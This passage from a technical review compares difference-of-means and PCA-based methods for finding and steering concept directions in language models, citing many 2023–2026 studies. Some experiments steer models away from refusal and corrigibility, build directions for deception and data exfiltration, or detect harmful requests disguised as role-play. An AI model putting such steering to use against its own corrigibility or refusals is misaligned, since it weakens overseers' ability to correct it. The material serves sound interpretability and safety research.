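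The choice of token can matter more than any of this. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the same method (an RFM) and changed only the token they took activations from. Their prompts all end with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. Directions from the first token of this marker steered Llama-3.1-8B successfully towards 74.5% of fears, such as a fear of marriage, and 72.5% of moods. Directions from the last token succeeded for 10.3% of fears and 99.0% of moods.

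Across 512 concepts, the average success rate with the closing token was 49.3%. Choosing a token at each layer based on its attention to the words that introduced the concept raised the rate to 78.2%. The trend was similar with DoM, PCA and two kinds of regression. A study that tests DoM and LAT at a single token could therefore rank them differently from one that tests them at an adjacent token.

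### Steering seven behaviours

Im and Li made the most direct comparison of DoM with PCA on pair differences for steering. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They added each vector at layer 13 and chose its multiplier, from 0.5 to 3, on a validation set. They then repeated the experiment with negative multipliers. The table gives the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over all seven behaviours.

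| Method | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM | 71.1% | 22.6% | 48.5 points |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | 23.1 points |
| PCA on differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | 11.4 points |

DoM steered best for every behaviour in both directions. A wrong sign does not seem to explain PCA's weaker results, because the probability was higher with positive multipliers than with negative ones for all seven behaviours.

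The length of the vectors is a bigger concern. The PCA vector has a length of 1, so even the largest multiplier moves an activation by only 3 units. The DoM vector is as long as the full distance between the class averages. The results for refusal suggest that the PCA vector was too short to have much effect. The probability of refusal was 64.5% when steering towards refusal with PCA and 63.0% when steering away, compared with 87.5% and 23.3% for DoM.

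Rescaling PCA's vector takes one line of code, though its wrong length could still count as a fault of PCA because the method produces it. A test of the directions alone would give both vectors the same length or tune the steering strength over a wide enough range, as in the 500-concept benchmark.

There is some evidence that the PCA vector pointed in the wrong direction, as well as being short. When Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the DoM and classifier vectors, but the line along which they differed was almost perpendicular to the PCA vector. This is expected if PCA takes every difference in the same order and centres them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against that form of LAT, but little evidence about the form that alternates the order.

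DoM's lead was smaller when the model answered in its own words. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10, then compared the ratings for steering towards each behaviour with those for steering away from it. DoM produced the largest difference for four behaviours and the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the classifier's difference was 7.58 and DoM's was 2.28. PCA's differences ranged from −0.46 to 0.14. This test used only multipliers of +1 and −1, which put the short PCA vector at an even greater disadvantage.

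Im and Li looked separately at questions where the model already preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. Adding the full-length DoM vector made that answer less likely for all seven behaviours, by 27 points on average. The classifier's vector made it more likely by about 8 points, and PCA's made it less likely by about 5.

The two-dimensional honesty example shows a possible reason. Adding μ = (4, 4) to an activation already at the honest average, (6, 4), gives (10, 8), which is beyond every honest example in the data. The theorem proving that DoM is optimal covers only the shift from negative to positive examples. It may therefore be better to steer only when the projection score is low.

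### Can very different vectors have the same effect?

If steering worked only along the model's true direction for a concept, one could use it to decide whether DoM or LAT had found that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one cannot. When αv is small, adding it to an activation changes the model's scores for the next token by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

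J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same approximate effect. Such a v₀ exists whenever the rank of J is lower than the number of dimensions, in which case infinitely many different vectors steer the model equally well.

To test this idea, the researchers extracted two vectors for each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one with DoM and one with PCA. They steered the models with each vector, and automatic classifiers rated the resulting text for the trait. The most striking result was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, but the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The researchers treat values below 0.2 as negligible and conclude that the vectors are behaviourally equivalent.

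Venkatesh and Kurapath applied PCA to the activations themselves, whereas LAT usually applies it to differences within pairs. Their version therefore corresponds to LAT with random pairs. A low cosine with DoM is unsurprising, because the direction along which activations vary most may have little to do with the trait.

They also cannot have aligned the signs, because three of the ten cosines were negative. Reversing the PCA vector for sentiment would change the cosine to +0.54 and the angle from 123 to 57 degrees. The vectors would still be quite different, but not nearly opposite.

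A difference of 0.19 does not show that the effects are the same. If each vector steered 100 independent responses, matching the number of prompts in the paper's other main test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.47. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to fall within the negligible range. Two of the ten differences, 0.23 and 0.25, were also above the threshold of 0.2.

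A small difference could also mean that neither vector changed the ratings much. The comparison measures the difference between the two steered outputs, but not how far each one moved from the unsteered output. Measuring those shifts would be especially useful for sentiment, because two vectors that push in opposite directions along DoM's line should have opposite effects if movement along that line affects the output.

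The model's raw output suggests that the classifiers missed real differences. In a related test, the researchers added a random perpendicular vector of equal length to DoM's vector. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with DoM alone moved the next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 118. If steering had the same effect with and without the random vector, the second distance would have been close to zero. The ratings were similar only because the classifiers measure a single property of the text.

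Successful steering shows that a vector affects the behaviour, but many other vectors might have the same effect. DoM and LAT could therefore perform equally well in a steering test even if the angle between their vectors is large. If DoM steers better, that does not show that it has found the only direction the model uses.

### Concepts with many values

Some concepts, such as "animal", have many values (cat, sparrow, lion) rather than a single opposite, as honesty does. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. They looked for a subspace with several dimensions, sampled points from it, and moved the model's activations towards those points. If the subspace for "animal" is good, this should make the model mention many different animals and only animals.

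Their extension of DoM takes the average activation for each value, subtracts every average from every other, and finds the leading directions of the resulting differences. For K values with averages μ₁, …, μ_K and overall average μ̄,

Σᵢ<ⱼ (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ = K Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ

The right-hand side is the covariance of the class averages, up to a constant, so extending DoM to many values turns it into PCA on those averages. With only two values, there is only one difference between averages, and the method returns the ordinary DoM direction.

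This method nearly tied with PCA on the individual activations. The table shows scores for Gemma-3-1B from 0 to 2, which combine the presence of the concept, fluency, relevance to the instruction and diversity.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Subspace from differences of means | 1.59 |
| Subspace from PCA | 1.58 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.39 |
| Single DoM direction | 1.04 |
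| Prompting | 0.98 |

Much of the two subspaces' advantage over the single direction comes from passing through the average activation for the concept rather than through the origin. Random points around the average did better than the DoM direction, even though they use no concept direction. This baseline was much weaker in the other three models, where the directions mattered more. Appapogu and colleagues did not test LAT on pair differences. Prompting beat all the methods on the larger models.

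### When to use each method

DoM is the better default when labelled examples are available and one direction is enough. It does not need pairs, tolerates classes of different sizes, and returns a vector with a usable length. The case for DoM is stronger when the texts are unmatched, because PCA can then pick up differences in topic and wording instead of the concept. With closely matched pairs, the choice matters much less, provided that LAT does not subtract the average difference between pairs before running PCA.

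LAT has an advantage when a researcher knows that the two texts in each pair are opposites but not which one is positive. For example, each question in a dataset might have one true and one false answer, with no record of which is which. If the labels were assigned at random, the differences would largely cancel in DoM's average, leaving mostly noise. PCA without centring gives the same direction regardless of the order within each pair, so a few labelled pairs are enough to set its sign. PCA is also the natural choice for a concept that needs several dimensions.

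For reading texts like those in the training set, a regularised classifier is usually worth the extra effort, especially if DoM's AUROC is below about 0.95. For steering, classifiers have done both much better and much worse than DoM, so both methods should be tested on the behaviour in question, with the strength tuned separately for each vector. The test should also cover more than one token and prompt, because in several of these studies the choice of token and prompt changed the results more than the choice between DoM and PCA did.

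## How are the two methods combined, and what can their agreement miss?

Researchers combine DoM and LAT in several ways. Some write LAT-style prompts but average the differences instead of running PCA. Some run PCA and use the class averages to set the sign and length of the result. Others use estimators that lie between the two methods, such as an average of differences scaled to length 1. One can also extract both vectors and compare them before using either. The comparison can expose errors from the formulas, but not errors in the texts, because both methods start from the same texts.

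### LAT prompts with a mean difference

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for directions in LLaMA-30B that show which of two responses follows an instruction better. The method they call LAT takes activations from 16 layers and subtracts one class average from the other, so the estimator is DoM. They tried it with a prompt they also used for another mean-difference method, and with one that followed LAT's template and ended "The probability that the responder followed the instruction is".

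They fitted each direction on one kind of data and tested it on another, for example fitting on easy programming tasks and testing on hard ones. Their score is the gain in accuracy over choosing the response to which the model assigns the higher probability, divided by the best accuracy they could reach by training on the target data. Across 15 such shifts, the LAT template averaged 4% and the other prompt 9%. Matching the best accuracy would have averaged 48%. The template did not help here, but the two versions also used activations from different tokens, so the wording may not be the cause.

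*L2V-CoT* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the same combination to transfer step-by-step reasoning from a language model to models that also process images. The researchers prompted the language model either to think step by step or to answer directly, subtracted the final-token activations of the paired responses, and averaged the differences. The vision models' activations had a different size, so the researchers filtered and resampled the vector before adding it to them. Average scores on visual reasoning tests rose by about 3 to 5 points in four models, for example from 40.7 to 44.7 in QwenVL. These gains show that the whole procedure works, but not whether a mean works better than a principal component.

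### Using the class averages to orient and scale a principal component

The simplest use of the class averages is to choose the sign of LAT's component v. *EasySteer* reverses v if the positive activations score lower on average than the negative ones, so that v has a positive cosine with the DoM vector μ. If v is almost perpendicular to μ, the two average scores are nearly equal and a few unusual texts can determine the sign.

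Fixing the sign does not help if PCA has found the wrong axis. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, steered LLaMA-2-7B on 15 texts for which its most likely next word was "king". The PCA vector for "male to female" made "queen" less likely relative to "king", and the vector for "lowercase to uppercase" made "King" less likely. Reversing these two vectors might have fixed the errors, but it would not have fixed the vector for "French to Spanish". That vector should have had no effect on either comparison, yet it pushed the model towards "King", and reversing it would have pushed the model away from "King".

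The class averages can also supply the length that a principal component lacks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a vector built from the first k components, c₁, …, c_k, after aligning their signs. If r_j is the share of variance that component j explains, the vector is

z = Σⱼ (rⱼ / Σ r) cⱼ, rescaled to ‖μ‖ z/‖z‖

The resulting vector has the same length as the DoM vector. This avoids the problem in Im and Li's steering test, where the PCA vector was much shorter. They note that another common choice, scaling a vector by the standard deviation of activations along it, does not guarantee the right length.

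The weights depend on how much the pairs vary along each component, not on how far apart the classes are. Suppose μ = (1, 3), and the two components lie along the axes and explain 60% and 20% of the variance. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, so z = (0.75, 0.25), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with μ. Projecting μ onto the same two components would give μ itself.

### Averaging normalised differences

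Nguyen and Leng propose an estimator that scales every difference to length 1, as some versions of LAT do, and then averages, as DoM does. They derive it from a statistical model. Let xᵢ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ be the direction of pair i's difference, and suppose that these directions scatter around the concept direction m according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for unit vectors. The probability density of xᵢ is proportional to exp(κ m · xᵢ), where κ measures how tightly the directions cluster. The log-likelihood of all the pairs is then, up to a constant,

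κ m · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The unit vector m that maximises the sum of the m · xᵢ points along the sum of the xᵢ, hence the name SAND, for "sum of activation-based normalized differences". Uncentred PCA on the same unit vectors instead maximises the sum of the squares (m · xᵢ)². Squaring removes the sign of m · xᵢ, so PCA ignores the order within each pair, which SAND uses.

SAND limits the influence of unusually long differences. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 8), where the first coordinate stands for honesty and the second for formality. The last pair also differs greatly in formality.

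| Method | Angle from the honesty axis |
|---|---|
| DoM | 45° |
| SAND | 17° |
| LAT, not centred | 73° |
| LAT on differences of length 1, not centred | 6° |

Scaling helps both methods here because the longest difference is the least typical one. If the longest differences came from the clearest examples of honesty, scaling would discard useful information.

If all the differences have the same length, SAND and DoM return the same direction. In Nguyen and Leng's experiments on truthfulness and utility, the two methods' directions were much closer to each other than to PCA's, especially in the middle and later layers. They suggest this is because transformer activations cluster in a narrow cone. A simpler explanation is that both methods take weighted averages of the same vectors. They also tried a version that measures each difference's length using the model's vocabulary vectors, which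 changes only the weights, and the result was very similar.

When they used SAND in place of PCA within the LAT procedure, accuracy improved by small amounts on most tests:

| Test | LAT with PCA | LAT with SAND |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 59.2% | 64.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.7% | 66.7% |

Each figure is an average over three sizes of LLaMA-2, and the PCA results come from Zou and colleagues. Much of the gain on OpenBookQA comes from the largest model, whose accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.5%. The tables do not include plain DoM, so the gains may come from averaging rather than from scaling the differences.

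*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists another intermediate method, which subtracts the negative average from every positive activation before PCA. If the PCA routine does not centre the data again, it works with the matrix

Σ⁺ + μμᵀ

where Σ⁺ is the covariance of the positive activations. The average difference stays in the matrix, and the method needs no pairs. If the routine does centre the data again, it removes μμᵀ and the earlier subtraction has no effect.

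### Combining several mean differences

Appapogu and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between many class averages to find a subspace for concepts such as "animal". *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to concepts that look different in different contexts. It groups the negative activations into clusters with averages aᵢ and the positive ones into clusters with averages bⱼ. Each pair of clusters then has its own steering vector,

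vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ

Each vector has a weight Pᵢⱼ. The method takes the weighted average v̄ of the vectors and runs PCA on their deviations from it. If the weights match the sizes of the clusters, v̄ is the ordinary DoM vector. With K clusters on each side, PCA needs at most 2K − 2 components to describe the deviations (8 for K = 5), even if activations have thousands of dimensions.

Centring the differences before PCA does no harm here, because the method adds their mean, v̄, back afterwards. DoM provides the average shift, and PCA describes how the shift varies between contexts.

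### Does it help to average the two vectors?

Another possibility is to scale the DoM and LAT vectors to length 1 and average them. Let a and b be the unit vectors and c their cosine. Then ‖a + b‖² = 2 + 2c and a · (a + b) = 1 + c, so the cosine between the average and either vector is

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c)/2)

| Cosine between DoM and LAT | Angle between them | Cosine of the average with each |
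|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.866 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.707 |
| −0.9 | 154° | 0.224 |

The average lies halfway between the two vectors, so averaging changes little when they agree closely. When they disagree, there is no clear reason why the best direction should be in the middle. For example, if DoM returns a direction for honesty and LAT returns one for formality, the average is an equal mixture of both. The last row shows that if the signs are not aligned, the two vectors mostly cancel, and what remains is largely the part on which they disagree.

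Averaging two estimates can reduce random error, but DoM and LAT share much of that error because they use the same texts. Collecting more texts reduces it more reliably. A brief search found no study comparing the average of the two vectors with either vector alone, so any benefit is speculative.

### Using the cosine as a check

Comparing the two vectors takes little extra work. *Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit for steering, uses PCA by default and switches to a mean difference when the user changes one setting.

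A low cosine between the DoM and LAT vectors is a reason to investigate before using either. The cause may be centring, a wrong sign or too few pairs. If none of these explains it, something other than the average difference probably varies strongly between pairs. Reading the pairs whose differences have the largest projections on the LAT vector may show what varies. The cosine alone does not show which method is wrong, and DoM may be fine.

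A high cosine between the two directions means that other variation is too weak or too evenly spread to move LAT's direction far from the average difference. But the average difference may still not represent the intended concept.

### When every positive text is longer

DoM and LAT can both pick up a difference in length, as in the earlier example of correct and incorrect programs. Suppose the honest text in every pair is about 2 higher than the dishonest one in honesty (the first coordinate) and 3 higher in length (the second), with a noise variance of 0.5 in each coordinate. DoM and uncentred LAT both return the direction (2, 3), so their cosine is 1, but this direction's cosine with pure honesty is only 0.55.

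On new pairs of the same kind, the honest text scores 2×2 + 3×3 = 13 higher on average, so the direction seems to work well. If the honest text is the shorter one, the difference becomes (2, −3) and the gap in scores becomes 4 − 9 = −5, so the honest text scores lower than the dishonest text.

The next table shows two ways to change the pairs.

| Pairs | DoM | LAT, not centred | Cosine between them |
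|---|---|---|---|
| Honest text always longer | (2, 3) | Same direction | 1 |
| Honest text longer in half the pairs, shorter in half | (2, 0) | Length | 0 |
| Equal lengths | (2, 0) | Honesty | 1 |

Balancing the lengths across the dataset corrects DoM, because the length differences cancel in the average. It does not correct LAT, because length now contributes more variation between pairs than honesty does. The two methods therefore agreed perfectly when both were wrong, and disagree on the balanced dataset, where DoM is right. Only matching the lengths within each pair corrects both.

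In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the leading principal component of Gemma-2-2B's earliest activations represents word length. This component distorted the differences between related words. For example, the difference between "Switzerland" and "Bern" did not match the difference between "Austria" and "Vienna", partly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. When they used linear discriminant analysis to remove such irrelevant directions, differences with the same meaning clustered much more tightly.

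Clymer and colleagues tested a case like the first row, with the lengths reversed. The better response was always shorter in the data used to fit the directions and always longer in the test data. With the non-LAT prompt, their mean-difference version of LAT scored 0.53, compared with 0.52 for random guessing, so the direction was of almost no use once length stopped pointing to the right answer. Guessing scores well above zero on this measure because the baseline, choosing the more probable response, did so badly.

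### When the prompt adds its own signal

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues warned in 2023 that unsupervised methods tend to find the most prominent feature in a model's activations, which may not be the one the researcher wants. Labels solve this problem only if the prominent feature does not differ between the classes.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined six contrasts in how a prompt frames a task. For awareness of evaluation, one version included "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and the other "A friend is asking you this casually". The other five contrasts concerned the model's supposed ability, the risk of errors, effort, the audience, and whether to answer strictly or explore. Each contrast had 200 pairs of prompts, with the same underlying question in both prompts of a pair.

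They computed the six mean differences in each of five models and ran PCA on them. A single component explained between 68% and 97% of the variance, which they interpret as a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". By contrast, the weight vectors of logistic regression classifiers for the six contrasts were nearly perpendicular, with no absolute cosine above 0.25. If the shared-signal interpretation is right, the six DoM vectors mostly represent the same thing despite their different names. LAT on the same pairs would probably find the signal too, since every difference would contain it.

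However, the evidence for this interpretation is incomplete. Both prompts in a pair contain an added framing, so a signal that only marks a prompt as modified should largely cancel in the difference. One contrast with an unusually long mean difference could dominate the PCA. Standard PCA also subtracts the average of the six vectors first, which would remove any signal they share equally. The cosines between the six mean differences would test the interpretation more directly. The nearly perpendicular classifiers are weak evidence of six separate concepts, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions.

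### Opposites and reversed labels

Both methods can also make the same error when negative texts express the opposite of a concept, as they often did for three of Henry's concepts, causation, deception and moral valence. In human ratings of 180 pairs, causation and deception passed in about 63% of cases, compared with at least 76% for 14 other concepts. For moral valence, only 45% of individual ratings were valid, and none of its ten pairs met the standard for agreement between raters.

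Negative texts of this kind change what the projection score means. Suppose morally good texts lie at +2 on an axis, neutral texts at 0 and bad texts at −2. DoM and LAT both find this axis. But if someone uses the score to detect whether a text has any moral content, bad texts will rank below neutral ones. Reversing the axis would not fix this, because texts with moral content lie at both ends.

Human readers found the problem. Henry points out that automatic tests of separation can't detect it, since a classifier separates opposites perfectly. The cosine between DoM and LAT can't detect it either.

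Henry also found that about 72% of the original pairs for exfiltration (secretly copying data out of a system) had their labels reversed. With such labels, DoM estimates

0.28μ − 0.72μ = −0.44μ

so it points the wrong way and is less than half as long as it should be. Reversing a pair does not affect LAT without centring, so LAT still finds the correct axis, but the faulty labels then give it the wrong sign. The two vectors could have a cosine close to 1 and both point away from exfiltration. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the direction again.

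### When context and label come apart

Karlekar and colleagues measured how badly DoM can fail when a concept usually appears in one context. In one experiment, the concept was whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the context was whether the subject contained a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of the plural subjects had such a clause, compared with 5% of the singular ones. The researchers then tested the direction on data where this correlation was the same, absent or reversed. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 at layer 10.

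| Method | Same relationship | No relationship | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoM | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

A classifier that ignored number and only detected relative clauses should score 95%, 50% and 5%. DoM evidently learned to detect the clause, because its scores are almost the same here and identical at another layer of GPT-2 and in two other models.

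The algebra shows why. Let p be the change in the activation from singular to plural, and s the change from adding a relative clause. The plural average contains p + 0.95s and the singular average contains 0.05s, so

μ = p + 0.9s

If p and s are perpendicular and the threshold is the midpoint, DoM misclassifies typical plural subjects without a clause once s is about 5% longer than p. The experiment did not include LAT, but LAT would probably do no better. If it used independent opposite-class pairs, M would contain μμᵀ plus extra variation along s, because a few subjects in each class do not follow the pattern. The clause would then have more influence on LAT than on DoM.

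CARE, the method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, uses labels for the context as well as the concept. It learns one direction that all contexts share and a separate correction for each context, perpendicular to the shared direction. For a text from context z, the score is

w₀ · h + w_z · h + b

where w₀ is the shared direction, w_z the correction and b a constant. The shared direction can be used alone if the context is unknown.

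The gap was large on harmful requests too. In training, most harmful requests were disguised, for example as role-play, and most harmless ones were direct. When the researchers reversed this pattern, accuracy in Gemma-2B fell from 94.7% to 44.0% for DoM and from 91.0% to 81.5% for CARE's shared direction. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, both did poorly on the reversed data, with 44.5% accuracy for CARE's shared direction and 24.0% for DoM.

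### Checks for shared errors

A test set should break the link between the concept and other features that might distinguish the classes. If honest texts tend to be longer than dishonest ones, for example, the test set should include short honest texts and long dishonest ones, and accuracy should be reported separately for each combination of length and honesty. Testing on a new dataset can also help. On 400 prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuard, split equally between direct and disguised requests, DoM was 65.2% accurate and CARE's shared direction was 79.7% accurate.

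Testing a classifier on new material doesn't rule out a confound that the new material shares with the old. Li and colleagues applied their metacognition classifiers to factual questions from a different benchmark, and the average accuracy for Qwen3-14B was 94%, higher than on the original tasks. But they reused the same framing sentences, so a classifier that detected only the wording of those sentences could also have scored well. Rewriting the sentences would make the test stricter.

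**Controlled pairs.** Matching the texts for length, format and topic removes known differences, and reading a sample of pairs can reveal unexpected ones. Another option is to subtract one difference from another. Clymer and colleagues added a question about whether a response followed the instruction, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For a good response, "Yes" is true, so the difference between the two activations is y + t, where y is the change from "No" to "Yes" and t is the change from false to true. For a bad response, it is y − t. Subtracting gives

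(y + t) − (y − t) = 2t

which removes the effect of the word "Yes". The response itself is the same with both answers, so its length should cancel as well. Yet in the test that reversed the lengths, this method scored 0.45, below random guessing. One possible reason is that they kept only the 48 attention heads that best predicted the training labels. Length predicted those labels perfectly, so this step may have favoured heads sensitive to length.

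**Interventions.** If a direction matters to the model, removing it should have a larger effect than removing a random one. Henry projected out concept directions in 472 combinations of concept and model, and compared each with ten random directions. The concept directions reduced the separation between the classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for the random ones, and always had the larger effect. (This excludes 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction had not reduced separation.)

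This is a weak test because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, so its effect is almost certain to be tiny. In the length example, removing (2, 3) would eliminate the average difference between the classes and have a much larger effect than removing a random direction, even though (2, 3) represents length more than honesty. For steering, the random vector should also have the same norm as the DoM vector, as in *Steering Awareness*'s control, because a vector with a larger norm usually has a larger effect.

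Successful steering can also hide a confound. In the experiment on plural subjects, Karlekar and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards the opposite number and measured the ratio of the original verb form's likelihood to the opposite form's. On the reversed data, where DoM classified number with only 6% accuracy, steering with the DoM vector reduced this ratio to 0.31, making the opposite form the more likely of the two. The vector μ = p + 0.9s still contains the full change in number, even though the clause dominates its scores.

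A more informative control is a direction for the suspected confound, such as the average activation of long texts minus that of short ones. If removing or adding this direction has nearly the same effect as doing so with the honesty direction, the two may be hard to tell apart. Measuring side effects can also reveal a confound. In the length example, adding (2, 3) would shift activations further towards "long" than towards "honest", so longer replies under steering would suggest that the honesty direction also contains length.
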